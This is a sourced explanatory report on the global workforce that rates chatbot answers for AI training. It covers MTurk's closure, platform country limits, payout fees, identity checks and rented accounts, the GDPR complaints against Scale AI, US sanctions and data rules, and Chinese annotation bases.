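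Many of these roles are probably restricted to certain countries. The board's front page that day included an advert from the vendor Turing for "AI Assistant Raters - US Based" and one from another company, micro1, for an English language expert in Nigeria. Such limits can give people in a country access to work as well as exclude them from it. A laboratory that wants a model to understand Nigerian English has good reason to look for raters in Nigeria, and a worldwide advert might attract very few of them.

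The 18 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because the other 82 per cent could include roles limited to one country, roles open to dozens of countries and roles whose adverts gave no clear location. "Worldwide" may also mean only the countries that the platform accepts.

Postings also don't measure hours worked. One advert can recruit a single specialist for a week or a thousand raters for a year, and some of the adverts on the board were more than a year old. The board also covers transcription, robotics and other work that doesn't involve comparing answers. Tasks that a platform offers directly to existing workers may not appear as job postings. The share of preference data that comes from worldwide roles could therefore be much higher or lower than 18 per cent.

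### The end of Mechanical Turk

While newer platforms were adding workers, Amazon closed MTurk, the best-known older one, to new customers on 30 July 2026. MTurk launched in 2005 and was Anthropic's main source of raters in 2022. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported that existing customers could keep using it, but that Amazon would add no new features.

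Less than a month later, Amazon announced that it would shut the platform completely. Kauffman (2026), who once worked full-time on MTurk and later became an organiser with the worker-run group Turkopticon, describes the announcement in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. She reports that news of the closure broke on 25 August, but only a fraction of users saw a banner on the site. Most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another, and Amazon's email arrived two days later. The platform closed on 30 September.

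Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its programmes. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) mainly covered outstanding payments and refunds, and the company later gave workers until 30 November to confirm how they wanted to receive their money. The closure also removed MTurk workers from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, where customers could send them data to label or model outputs to review.

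The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites Amazon documentation that listed more than 500,000 MTurk workers in 190 countries, but notes that the count wasn't recent and that Amazon hadn't disclosed how many workers were still active. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the company asked applicants for their country of residence and then reviewed each application, and some qualifications were available only in certain places. US citizens living abroad couldn't work on the platform.

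MTurk's closure probably changes little for the leading laboratories, which The Decoder reports now tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Workers had been leaving too. *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an In These Times article by Krista Pawloski, another former MTurk worker and Turkopticon organiser, names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as competitors that had taken a growing share of the market. There were also doubts about how much human judgment MTurk still supplied. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland that found up to 46 per cent of MTurk workers were using AI models to complete their tasks.

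The effect may be greater on academics and smaller companies that used MTurk to collect judgments cheaply. Many of them will presumably move to Prolific, where people can sign up from far fewer countries. Researchers also can't return to MTurk to check whether its workers would still make the choices Anthropic's raters made in 2022.

Former MTurk workers now have to meet another platform's conditions. An American can apply to any of the main competitors, subject to their tests and waitlists. Someone in Pakistan can try Mercor but not Prolific, and someone in Ethiopia can use neither. MTurk's closure may shift the pool of workers towards richer countries. The size of any shift depends on where MTurk's active workers lived in its last years, which Amazon's figure of 190 countries doesn't show.

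## How do payment and identity checks narrow the workforce?

Besides living in an accepted country, a worker needs a way to receive money from abroad and identity documents that the platform can verify. Some people who lack one of these work anyway through accounts that belong to someone in another country, so their judgments enter the data under the wrong country.

### How earnings reach a worker abroad

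Suppose a rater in Nairobi earns $20 by comparing chatbot answers for an American platform. The money first appears as a balance on the rater's account, once the platform or its customer has approved the work. Amazon gave MTurk customers up to 30 days to approve a task and held back new workers' earnings for at least their first ten days. Outlier is quicker, and says it pays every Tuesday for the week that ended at midnight on Monday.

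The platform may also need tax details. MTurk workers outside the US had to give their tax status, name and permanent address, which Amazon used to complete an American tax form and decide whether to withhold US tax. They could not take any tasks until they completed this "tax information interview", so those who couldn't complete it were excluded from the workforce.

The platform then hands the money to a payment company. Appen uses Dots, which can send earnings to a bank account, to an online wallet such as PayPal, Payoneer or Airtm, or to a gift card. Some of these options don't exist in every country, and even where a wallet operates, its users may be able to send money but not receive it. PayPal attributes this restriction to "the complexities of global finance". Its *Onboarding sellers overview* warns other businesses not to sign up sellers in these "send-only" countries for services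 that receive payments.

Finally, the rater has to convert the dollars to Kenyan shillings and withdraw them, and the wallet or bank may charge for one or both steps. Appen advises its workers to check beforehand whether their bank caps incoming payments or limits payments in dollars.

It's hard to tell how often payments fail. Outlier reported in an undated post, *a better way to pay*, that over the previous 12 weeks it had resolved 96 per cent of questions about pay within ten days. It didn't give the number of questions, and the figure can't include people who never signed up because they couldn't receive the money.

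### Gift cards, PayPal and Airtm

MTurk let workers in the United States choose between a bank transfer and an Amazon.com gift card. Workers elsewhere could always take gift cards, but only those Amazon considered eligible could transfer their earnings to a US bank account. Amazon suggested that they use a service such as Hyperwallet to move the money to a local bank. Everyone else received only Amazon credit, which is of little use to someone who needs to pay rent. Amazon's figure of 190 countries therefore probably included many where few people could treat MTurk as a job.

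DataAnnotation pays only through PayPal, so it can't recruit workers in countries where PayPal users can't receive money, even if people there write English well.

PayPal's Payouts service lets a business send money to many people at once. PayPal's list of eligible countries, updated on 30 June 2026, has 93 entries. Residents of India, Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela can receive and withdraw money through the service. The list omits Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Egypt, which together have roughly 900 million inhabitants, according to United Nations figures. It also omits South Korea and Taiwan, so the gaps don't simply follow income.

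A country's absence from PayPal's payouts list doesn't prove that PayPal users there can't receive money, because the list covers only one service. For example, *A door to PayPal, opened part way* (Naish, 2026) reports that Maldivians became able to receive PayPal money on 15 June 2026 through a partnership with the telecoms company Ooredoo, although they still couldn't open merchant accounts. By 29 June, 2,159 people had activated wallets. PayPal updated the list the next day, and the Maldives isn't on it.

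Nigeria may be a similar but much larger case. For years, PayPal prevented Nigerians from receiving payments, citing fraud concerns. TechCabal's *PayPal returns to Nigeria after two decades. This time through Paga* (2026) describes how a partnership with Paga, a Nigerian payments company, allowed Nigerians to receive payments starting in January 2026. DataAnnotation doesn't specify which PayPal service it uses, so it's unclear whether the new arrangement would let Nigerians work there.

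Outlier pays workers through PayPal, Airtm or ACH bank transfer. ACH transfers money between US bank accounts, so workers abroad who don't have one must use PayPal or Airtm. Airtm is an online wallet where people can hold dollars and exchange them for local currency. In its marketing, the company calls Airtm the "go-to payment method for Outlier users" and names India, Bangladesh and Pakistan as places where such work is becoming a viable source of income. It gives no figures for this, but two of those three countries are missing from PayPal's payouts list, so demand for an alternative there is plausible.

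### What is left of $20

Appen publishes enough detail to estimate what the rater in Nairobi would receive. According to CrowdGen's *payout options and fees*, a transfer to a Kenyan bank costs $2.22 plus 1.38 per cent of the payment. Appen withholds 2 per cent, up to $20, from payments to PayPal accounts outside the United States.

Bank transfer: $20.00 − $2.22 − $0.28 = $17.50

PayPal: $20.00 − $0.40 = $19.60

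The PayPal figure is the amount that reaches the wallet, before PayPal charges for converting it to shillings. The bank transfer would be the better choice only if those charges exceeded $2.10, or about 11 per cent of the balance. An American who takes one payment a month receives the full $20 through either channel.

Fixed bank transfer fees hurt workers who earn small amounts. In Kenya, a transfer costs $4.98, or 2.5 per cent, on a $200 payment, but 12.5 per cent on a $20 payment. In Zambia, where the fixed fee is $6.27, a transfer takes about a third of a $20 payment. Zambia also isn't on PayPal's payouts list. Appen holds back any payment smaller than its fees until the worker has earned more, so a Zambian who chose a bank transfer and earned $5 in a month would receive nothing that month.

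Payments in this work are often small because the tasks may run out after an hour or two. Someone trying out a platform will probably earn little at first, and a high fee on that first payment could easily lead them to quit.

The table applies the same calculation to several countries. It also shows how much coverage differs between the two channels.

| Country | On PayPal's payouts list (June 2026) | Appen's bank transfer fee, according to CrowdGen | Left from $20 by bank transfer |
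|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | $1.14 + 1.20% | $18.62 |
| Pakistan | No | $1.35 + 1.29% | $18.39 |
| Kenya | Yes | $2.22 + 1.38% | $17.50 |
| Bangladesh | No | $2.39 + 1.21% | $17.37 |
| Zambia | No | $6.27 + 1.51% | $13.43 |
| Venezuela | Yes | None listed | – |
| Nigeria | No | None listed | – |
| Ethiopia | No | None listed | – |

Appen lists bank transfer fees for 66 countries and territories outside the United States, about a third of the 200 countries it advertises. Workers in the other countries may need to be paid by digital wallet, gift card or international bank transfer.

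Venezuela has no entry for bank transfers, so wallets matter more there. PayPal lists it as a country where people can receive and withdraw money. Airtm, where available, would be the other obvious choice. Appen's published fee for Airtm is 2.15 per cent, which would leave $19.57 of a $20 payment, almost the same as PayPal's $19.60. Both wallets then add their own charges. How much a Venezuelan can spend depends largely on the wallet's exchange rate and on whether a local bank will accept the money. Workers may also want to hold dollars because Venezuela's currency has lost value so quickly.

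A Venezuelan's access to work depends on which payment companies a platform uses. Outlier's unofficial 2025 country list included Venezuela, and Outlier pays through both wallets. Mercor doesn't support Venezuela, but this may be because of sanctions rather than gaps in its payment companies' coverage.

### Proving who and where you are

Platforms check identity partly because they pay people they have never met. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the Berlin-based research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes the usual process. Applicants enter a name, address and phone number, and confirm the number by text message. They then provide an identity document and tax information, and set up a way to receive money, usually PayPal. After that, the platform can open the account for work.

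A company called Persona checks the identities of Outlier's workers. Workers send it images of an identity document and a recording of their face, which are meant to show that the document is genuine and belongs to the person holding the phone. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's privacy policy also covers facial measurements, and that Scale AI can keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the platform.

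Platforms also estimate a worker's location from their computer's internet address. Outlier checks for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make users appear to be elsewhere, and platforms generally block people they catch using one. These checks can continue after sign-up. On some projects, Scale AI captures an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, according to an August 2026 notice that Popular AI describes. Automated systems then scan the images for problems, and in severe cases a single image can lead to a suspension or withheld pay.

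Each requirement excludes some honest applicants. Outlier requires a local identity document, which could be a problem for a refugee whose only papers come from the country they fled. It also requires anyone living abroad on a visa to have permission to work. MTurk's automated identity check usually took a few minutes, but Amazon treated a failure as final, so workers who failed could not take part.

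Workers can also lose access later. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One worker in India compared answers from two AI models for about five hours a day over roughly three days. While the worker was waiting to be paid $20 to $30, Outlier sent an email alleging a policy breach and suspended the account. The worker received no payment and no proper explanation. This is one person's testimony, and it's unclear what the alleged breach was or whether the worker's judgments stayed in the customer's dataset.

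### Renting someone else's account

Some people who can't open an account, or can open only one that pays badly, use somebody else's. In the simplest arrangement, a person in an eligible country passes the checks and lets a worker elsewhere do the tasks. The platform pays the account's owner, who gives the worker a share. Because the owner is a real person with a real bank account or wallet, the payment records look normal. Other workers buy a verified account outright.

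AlgorithmWatch's reporters found people trading accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Outlier came up most often, but traders also offered accounts on Prolific and Appen's CrowdGen. A reporter with Spanish residency posed as a possible partner, and a man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the reporter's details to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The reporters stopped when Outlier requested a photo of an identity document. They also paid another trader $100 in two instalments for an account, but the trader then demanded another $50 and never handed it over.

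In a second experiment, the reporters posed as a Romanian who owned accounts and offered workers 40 per cent of the earnings, or $8 of the $20 in the earlier example. Six people from Kenya replied. One showed evidence that he had worked on a Canadian account the previous week and said its owner let him keep half. Another showed project names and dates from an Italian account.

Exclusion helps to explain why Kenyans were so prominent in the account trade. Scale AI's Remotasks had employed many people there before it pulled out in 2024, leaving workers who knew the job but could no longer do it legitimately. Pay is another motive. Outlier pays less in poorer countries, so someone in India who can open an account legally may still want a European one. An Indian man offered the reporters his own account for $25, and they found little interest in Indian accounts because of the low pay. Stricter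 country lists and larger pay differences both make the trade more worthwhile.

AlgorithmWatch suspects that some traders belong to criminal networks, and one member of the WhatsApp group invited the reporter to join a credit card fraud. But not everyone involved should be treated as a criminal. A specialist in gig work told the reporters that undocumented migrants borrow delivery riders' accounts from friends, sometimes for free. Families may also share one account and take turns working. In all of these cases, the platform has verified one person and receives work from another.

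AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting work, that it looks for suspicious behaviour and that it deactivates accounts when necessary. There is some evidence of enforcement. One Kenyan who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American student in Germany who worked for Outlier noticed the company banning significantly more people.

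### The complaints against Scale AI

Closer checks make it harder to rent an account, but they also require platforms to collect more information about everybody else. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, alleging breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb objects to extensive tracking and to a biometric check that workers have to go through to earn money.

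Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters, adds that Outlier allegedly repeated its identity checks without explanation. The other main allegation is that software tracks workers while they use the site. Reuters reported as many as 19 trackers, and DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the data from a work session could be turned into a video replay. Four workers asked for copies of their personal data and, according to noyb, got no answer.

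Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the company called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". In its statement to Reuters, Scale AI said that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect customers' confidential information and pay people accurately. The allegations are not findings by a regulator, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision.

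Popular AI points out that Scale AI's notice on screen monitoring relies on the company's "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, rather than on workers' consent. This legal basis requires weighing a business's needs against people's rights. Workers can refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it. The notice applies only to the screen-recording tool, so it doesn't settle whether the identity checks are lawful.

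Face scans currently exclude people who object to them, much as document checks exclude people without the right documents. If regulators made Scale AI check workers less often, more Europeans might be willing to join, but it could also become easier for someone other than the account holder to work on a European account.

### Can a recorded location be trusted?

When a Kenyan compares answers on a Canadian account, the platform's records will normally show a Canadian rater. The wrong label doesn't change how the judgment affects the reward model, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whose judgments the model learned, including a laboratory that relies on its vendor's records.

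Errors in raters' recorded locations probably don't cancel out. People in a badly paid or excluded country have good reason to claim to be in a well-paid one, and few people have reason to do the opposite. Records are therefore likely to overstate the share of raters in North America and Europe and understate the share in countries such as Kenya. If a platform doesn't accept Kenyans, its records could show no raters in Kenya even if some were working from Nairobi.

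Wrong labels can also hide differences between countries. Suppose that 70 per cent of Canadians and 40 per cent of Kenyans prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. If Kenyans make one in ten of the judgments recorded as Canadian, the Canadian figure becomes:

0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 per cent

A comparison with a reliable Kenyan sample would then find a gap of 27 percentage points instead of 30. Weighting could make this worse, because a laboratory that counted Canadian judgments twice to make up for having too few would also double the influence of the Kenyan judgments mislabelled as Canadian.

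Two things may limit the damage to preference data. Several of the workers AlgorithmWatch spoke to specialised in mathematics or science, where the right answer doesn't depend on the country. Someone using a Canadian account might also try to judge as a Canadian would, to avoid attention or to follow the instructions, although it's doubtful that anyone could do this consistently on matters of taste.

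How common this is remains very uncertain. The WhatsApp group in AlgorithmWatch's investigation had about 1,000 members, roughly one for every 900 of the more than 900,000 freelancers that noyb attributes to Outlier. But the members included buyers, sellers, swindlers and at least one undercover reporter, and there were other groups. The man who approached the reporter claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. That would be 3,650 a year, equal to about 0.4 per cent of Outlier's freelancers, but traders have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

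These figures show that the trade exists and is organised, but they can't be turned into an error rate. The number of adverts could overstate the trade, since some sellers take the money and deliver nothing. Counting accounts could understate its effect on the data, because a team working full-time on rented accounts may produce far more judgments than the same number of casual workers. Outlier could better estimate the scale from the accounts it has deactivated, but its statement to AlgorithmWatch contained no numbers.

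## Whom do sanctions and national data rules exclude?

Toloka cites sanctions among its reasons for barring residents of 17 countries. Sanctions stop American companies from paying annotators in a few places, which together have less than 2 per cent of the world's population. Most people whom platforms turn away live in countries where US sanctions would generally not prevent a platform from hiring them.

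### Embargoes and lists of names

US sanctions take two main forms. An embargo restricts business with a whole territory, whoever lives there. List-based sanctions restrict business with particular people, companies and banks that the government names. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers both.

Cuba is subject to two kinds of US sanctions programme. OFAC's *Does E.O. 14404 alter U.S. sanctions on Cuba* (2026) describes the agency's older Cuban regulations as a "jurisdictional" programme focused on Cuba and Cuban nationals. An executive order of May 2026 added a second programme, which lets the government sanction individual foreigners who meet certain criteria.

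If a country is under only list-based sanctions, a platform checks each annotation applicant's name against the list, and nearly everyone passes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OFAC Issues General Licenses Authorizing Activities Involving the Venezuelan Oil Sector* explains that the restrictions also cover any company in which listed persons own at least half. A vendor that subcontracts annotation therefore has to find out who owns the subcontractor.

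US sanctions appear to bar an American platform from paying someone in Tehran to compare chatbot answers. The University of South Florida's *Sanctions & Embargoes* lists importing services from Iran among the things that US persons may not do, and comparing answers is presumably such a service. The ban dates from October 1987, when President Reagan imposed an embargo on Iranian goods and services, according to OFAC's *An overview of O.F.A.C. Regulations involving Sanctions against Iran*.

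The platform would probably be exporting a service to Iran as well. According to OFAC's *Iran Sanctions* FAQ, a bank exports services when it operates an account for somebody in Iran. A worker's platform account isn't a bank account, but it holds a balance and gives access to software, so a cautious lawyer would probably treat the two alike. OFAC's test is whether the client is "ordinarily resident" in Iran, so an Iranian who has settled in Toronto can usually work for an American platform.

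The University of South Florida counts surveys and interviews inside Iran as prohibited exports of services, and OFAC's page on its Iran programme lists a guidance letter on the same subject. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is much like a survey, so even an American project that relied on unpaid volunteers might need permission. It's less clear how the ban applies when people find a public website by themselves.

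US sanctions bind American citizens, permanent residents and companies. For Iran and Cuba, they also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. An American laboratory couldn't avoid the ban by buying judgments from workers in Iran through a German vendor, because the service would still come from Iran.

Other foreign companies have more freedom, but using it can be risky. Greenberg Traurig notes that OFAC can impose "secondary sanctions" on businesses with no ties to the United States, for example if they give material assistance to someone on the Venezuelan list. A vendor in Berlin whose largest customer is an American laboratory therefore has little reason to test what the rules allow.

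### Exemptions and licences

US law exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, from most embargoes. An American laboratory could probably use comparisons that Iranian researchers had already published. But the exemption doesn't cover material that doesn't exist yet, so the laboratory couldn't commission new comparisons from the same researchers.

OFAC can also authorise business that an embargo would otherwise forbid. A general licence allows anyone to carry out a certain activity, while a specific licence goes to one applicant. OFAC's guidance on Iran (2024) describes a general licence for internet communication, which covers some work by Iranian software developers on anti-censorship tools. Ordinary annotation fits this licence poorly. OFAC encourages people with other projects that support internet freedom in Iran to apply for a specific licence, and the software site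 GitHub obtained one in January 2021 to serve Iranian developers. A laboratory seeking one for annotation would have to persuade OFAC that comparing chatbot answers serves a similar purpose.

US sanctions rules for Cuba are more permissive here, despite the embargo. As of June 2026, 31 C.F.R. § 515.582 authorises Americans to make any payment needed to import certain services from independent private entrepreneurs. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that all services from such entrepreneurs qualify if the seller can document independence from the state, and that a self-employment licence from the Cuban government is enough. On this reading, a self-employed Cuban with that documentation could legally rate answers for an American platform.

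Paying that person has become harder. OFAC widened several permissions for internet services and Cuban software in May 2024, but the policy has since reversed. OFAC explains that on 30 September 2026 American banks lost their authorisation to keep accounts solely in the name of Cuban private entrepreneurs, and had to block the existing ones. They can also no longer process payments between foreign parties that only pass through the United States, so a European platform that paid Cubans in dollars would have lost an important channel. Some accounts can still receive certain authorised payments, according to El Imparcial's *EEUU revocará el permiso que permitía a emprendedores privados cubanos mantener cuentas* (2026). A platform would also have to check that the permission to import services had survived the September changes.

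OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 2(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14404* (2026) then gave foreign companies another reason to stay away by exposing foreign persons in Cuba's technology sector to sanctions from 5 November. Two weeks later OFAC clarified that working in the sector doesn't automatically put anyone on the sanctions list, but it warned of "sanctions risk". It also reminded Americans that they still may not deal with any Cuban national without an exemption or authorisation. It is unclear whether someone who rates chatbot answers in Havana works in the technology sector, and few platforms would pay for legal advice on that question to get a $20 task done.

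### Where the law stood in late 2026

The table gives the general position for an ordinary resident who is not on any sanctions list.

| Place | Main US sanctions | Could an American platform pay an ordinary resident? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Embargo | Not without a licence |
| Cuba | Embargo and a list | Possibly, if the person is an independent entrepreneur |
| North Korea | Near-total ban | Not without a licence |
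| Crimea and occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk | Regional embargoes | Not without a licence |
| Syria | List only | Yes |
| Venezuela | Government and listed persons | Yes, if the bank is not blocked or a licence covers it |
| Russia | Lists, and bans on certain goods and services | Generally, through a bank that is not listed |

Sanctions on Syria have changed the most. President Trump ended the main programme from 1 July 2025, and in December he signed the repeal of the Caesar Act, a 2019 sanctions law. On 24 August 2026 the United States stopped classing Syria as a state sponsor of terrorism. OFAC's *Syria Sanctions Inactive and Archived* confirms that comprehensive sanctions are over, although former president Bashar al-Assad, his associates and various others remain sanctioned. US sanctions therefore no longer require platforms to turn away all Syrians.

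Sanctions on Iran, by contrast, have tightened. In November 2026 the Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key personnel, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*. On 2 December the department announced that it planned more measures (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). Exchange houses can bring foreign earnings into Iran, so an Iranian who rates answers through a borrowed account could now find it harder to collect the earnings, as well as to get the work.

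The Venezuelan sanctions target the state much more than the population. OFAC's *Venezuela-Related Sanctions* lists orders that block the property of the government and of certain other persons, and *Venezuela Sanctions Explained* (Martinez, 2026) notes that the state oil company remained blocked in November. OFAC's *General License No. 5AA* (2026) confirms that the regulations were still in force that month. These sanctions don't stop an American company from buying services from an ordinary person in Caracas. Paying that person could once have been difficult because their bank might be blocked, but in April 2026 OFAC authorised financial services involving certain Venezuelan banks. Sanctions therefore don't directly require Mercor to exclude Venezuela.

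US sanctions on Russia work mainly through lists of people, companies and banks, along with bans on importing certain goods and on selling Russia certain services, rather than through a countrywide embargo. OFAC was still revising the lists in September, when *Russia-related Designations Removals; Counter Narcotics Designation Removal* (2026) removed several names. OFAC's *General License No. 46E* rules out any transaction with a person located in Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, but that condition applies only to the Venezuelan oil transactions the licence covers. An American company can generally hire someone in Moscow to compare two chatbot answers, but it may struggle to pay them because many of the largest Russian banks are on the lists.

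Ordinary people in North Korea have almost no access to the internet, so platforms worry mainly about workers whom the government sends to earn foreign currency online. In May 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that North Korean IT workers were using false identities on freelance marketplaces. This gives platforms a legal reason for identity checks that also affect many people with no connection to North Korea.

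US executive orders of 2014 and 2022 restrict trade with Crimea and the Russian-controlled parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, but not with the rest of Ukraine. Platforms must therefore distinguish between people who may live near each other, and an internet address can be a poor guide to which side of the front line someone lives on. Toloka bars workers in parts of Ukraine, but Mercor asked people in the entire country not to start work. The embargoes do not require a nationwide exclusion, though Mercor may have had other reasons for it, such as the risks of the war.

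The embargoed populations make up a small share of the world's population. Iran has about 92 million people, North Korea about 27 million and Cuba about 11 million, and perhaps 5 million live in the occupied regions of Ukraine.

92 + 27 + 11 + 5 = 135 million people

135 million / 8,200 million ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 per cent

Prolific's April 2026 list left out about 80 per cent of the world's adults. Even if Prolific complied fully with every American embargo, the embargoes would account for only about one in 50 of those adults.

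### Why companies go further than the law

Refusing more people than sanctions law requires, known as over-compliance, can be a sensible business decision even when it is unfair to workers. OFAC can fine companies for accidental violations, and two payment companies that annotators commonly use have paid settlements for such mistakes. In 2015 PayPal agreed to pay about $7.7 million over 486 transactions worth roughly $44,000 in total. In 2021 Payoneer settled for about $1.4 million over 2,260 payments, many of them for people in embargoed places.

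A platform might keep a few dollars from a $20 annotation task. If a compliance officer has to spend half an hour checking one Venezuelan rater's bank, the platform loses money even when the payment is legal. Excluding Venezuela costs the platform almost nothing unless customers ask for Venezuelan raters. Payment companies have the same incentive to exclude it.

The best-documented withdrawals followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Upwork, which had supplied contractors to OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in March that it would suspend business in Russia and Belarus, and that existing contracts would have to wind down by 1 May. PayPal and Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, also suspended business in Russia. Neither Russia nor Belarus was under a general American embargo, so the companies went further than the sanctions required.

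Whether Upwork's decision was over-compliance depends on its motive. Upwork presented it as a response to the war, and many Western companies left Russia because staff, customers and the Ukrainian government wanted them to. But the sanctions were also changing from week to week and payment channels were closing, so staying would have been expensive. Russian freelancers lost the work in either case. This probably had little effect on the 2022 datasets, since OpenAI and Anthropic had collected most of their comparisons by then, but it removed a large group of educated workers from later ones.

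Toloka's history shows how sanctions and the war in Ukraine can split a workforce. The Russian internet company Yandex created Toloka in 2014, and many of its early workers were Russian. After the invasion, Yandex's Dutch parent company sought to leave Russia. In July 2024 it finished selling its Russian businesses to Russian investors. It kept Toloka and several other international businesses, and later renamed itself Nebius Group. In 2025 Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment company, led a $72 million investment in Toloka, and Nebius gave up majority voting control. Yandex kept its own task platform for workers in Russia.

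Toloka began in Russia but now bars people who live there. A Western laboratory that buys comparisons from it should therefore get none from people in Russia, apart from any who use false or borrowed accounts. Yandex can still use Russian raters for its own models. Toloka's general explanation doesn't identify which law, if any, requires the ban. It may simply be safer for a company with Russian origins to have no Russian workers when it sells to American customers.

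### The American rule on sensitive data

Few platforms accept people in mainland China. Sanctions don't explain this, because China is under no general American embargo, but a newer rule might explain part of it. The US Justice Department issued the rule in January 2025 to keep large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data away from six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It took effect on 8 April 2025.

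If an American laboratory hires a freelancer in the Chinese city of Shenyang to compare chatbot answers, that freelancer is a "covered person" because the rule covers foreigners who live primarily in a country of concern. It would not normally cover a Chinese citizen living in Berlin, unless that person worked for a covered company or the Justice Department had named them individually.

The rule also covers the contract of a rater who works as an independent contractor, because it restricts "vendor agreements", in which someone supplies goods or services for payment. If the laboratory employed the rater directly, the rule's category of employment agreements would apply instead.

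It is less obvious whether the rule covers the data. The rule applies to precise location, biometric, genetic, health and financial data, and to certain combinations of identifiers such as names and device numbers. A prompt that an annotator made up contains none of these, and neither does a message from a user who is nervous about a presentation, if nothing in the record identifies the user. But real conversations with chatbots often include symptoms, diagnoses and debts. Deleting the names doesn't exempt these conversations, because the rule also applies to anonymised data.

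There also has to be enough data. For health and financial information, the threshold is more than 10,000 Americans over 12 months, counted across dealings between the same two parties. For combinations of ordinary identifiers it is more than 100,000. Suppose the freelancer reads 100 conversations a day for 250 days, and one in 20 reveals something about a different American's health:

100 × 250 × 0.05 = 1,250 people

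This is far below the threshold. A Chinese vendor with 20 such raters would see the health information of 25,000 people, well above the threshold. The rule therefore affects vendors much more than individual freelancers. But being able to read data counts as access, so a freelancer who could search the laboratory's entire store of conversations might exceed the limit on the first day.

Even above the threshold, the rule still allows vendor agreements if the American company meets federal security requirements, keeps records and arranges audits. The security requirements are awkward for annotation because encryption can't hide text from a rater who has to read it. The laboratory would have to remove or mask details that could identify people, or give Chinese raters only prompts written for the purpose.

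A laboratory could therefore legally collect preferences in China by using invented prompts. But it would need to prove that its prompts contained no sensitive data, and it could avoid that work by hiring in Taiwan or Singapore. Toloka's ban and the rule's definition of China both cover Hong Kong and Macao as well as the mainland. This match is consistent with Toloka having followed the rule but doesn't prove that it did. Toloka also bars Myanmar, which the rule doesn't name.

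### China's own annotators

China's large annotation industry mostly serves Chinese companies. In 2024, its National Data Administration designated seven cities as bases for data labelling: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By early 2025, officials reported about 58,000 annotators at these bases. A national plan from around the same time set a target of more than 20 per cent annual growth for the industry until 2027.

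None of the seven is in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen or Hangzhou, where most of the well-known AI companies have their headquarters. Wages and rents are lower outside those cities, and local governments want the jobs. The search company Baidu had already opened a large labelling centre in the inland province of Shanxi in 2018. Vocational schools supply some of the workers. In 2023 the news site Rest of World described students who labelled data, often for very low pay, during internships required for graduation.

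These students may not have chosen the answers that Chinese chatbots imitate. Much of the work at labelling centres involves images for driverless cars, medical scans or recordings of speech. Comparing two long answers requires different skills, and Chinese developers also recruit graduates to do it. The government's figures, like the maps of delivery centres in other countries, don't separate preference data from other labelling work.

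The developers publish little about their annotators. Alibaba's 2024 technical report on Qwen2, a family of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), describes annotators ranking several answers to the same prompt but doesn't give their country, age or level of education. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model mentions that human annotators checked the accuracy of answers outside mathematics, code and similar subjects, but it doesn't describe the annotators either. Both reports give about as much information about annotators as Meta's report on Llama 2, and much less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports from 2022.

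It's still reasonable to infer that most human raters for Chinese models live in mainland China. They need to read Chinese, domestic labour is cheap and plentiful, and Chinese law makes the work easier to supervise at home. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the public to write clear labelling instructions and train their annotators. The rules also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". On a question about the Communist Party, a rater's choice may therefore reflect the instructions more than the rater's opinions. Raters are much freer to follow their own taste when choosing between the warm and blunt replies to the nervous presenter.

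Some preference judgments are made without a human rater. To train the helpfulness reward model for its R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek used about 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 pick the better answer in each pair. People still influenced these choices indirectly, because V3's training included human writing and human checks, but it is very hard to tell which countries those people lived in.

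People who rated answers for American models may have influenced Chinese models too. Developers everywhere can train on public preference datasets, including Anthropic's. They can also train on answers from a competitor's model, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A Chinese model trained to imitate an American one picks up some of the habits that raters in Ohio or Manila rewarded, even though no platform connects those raters with the Chinese developer.

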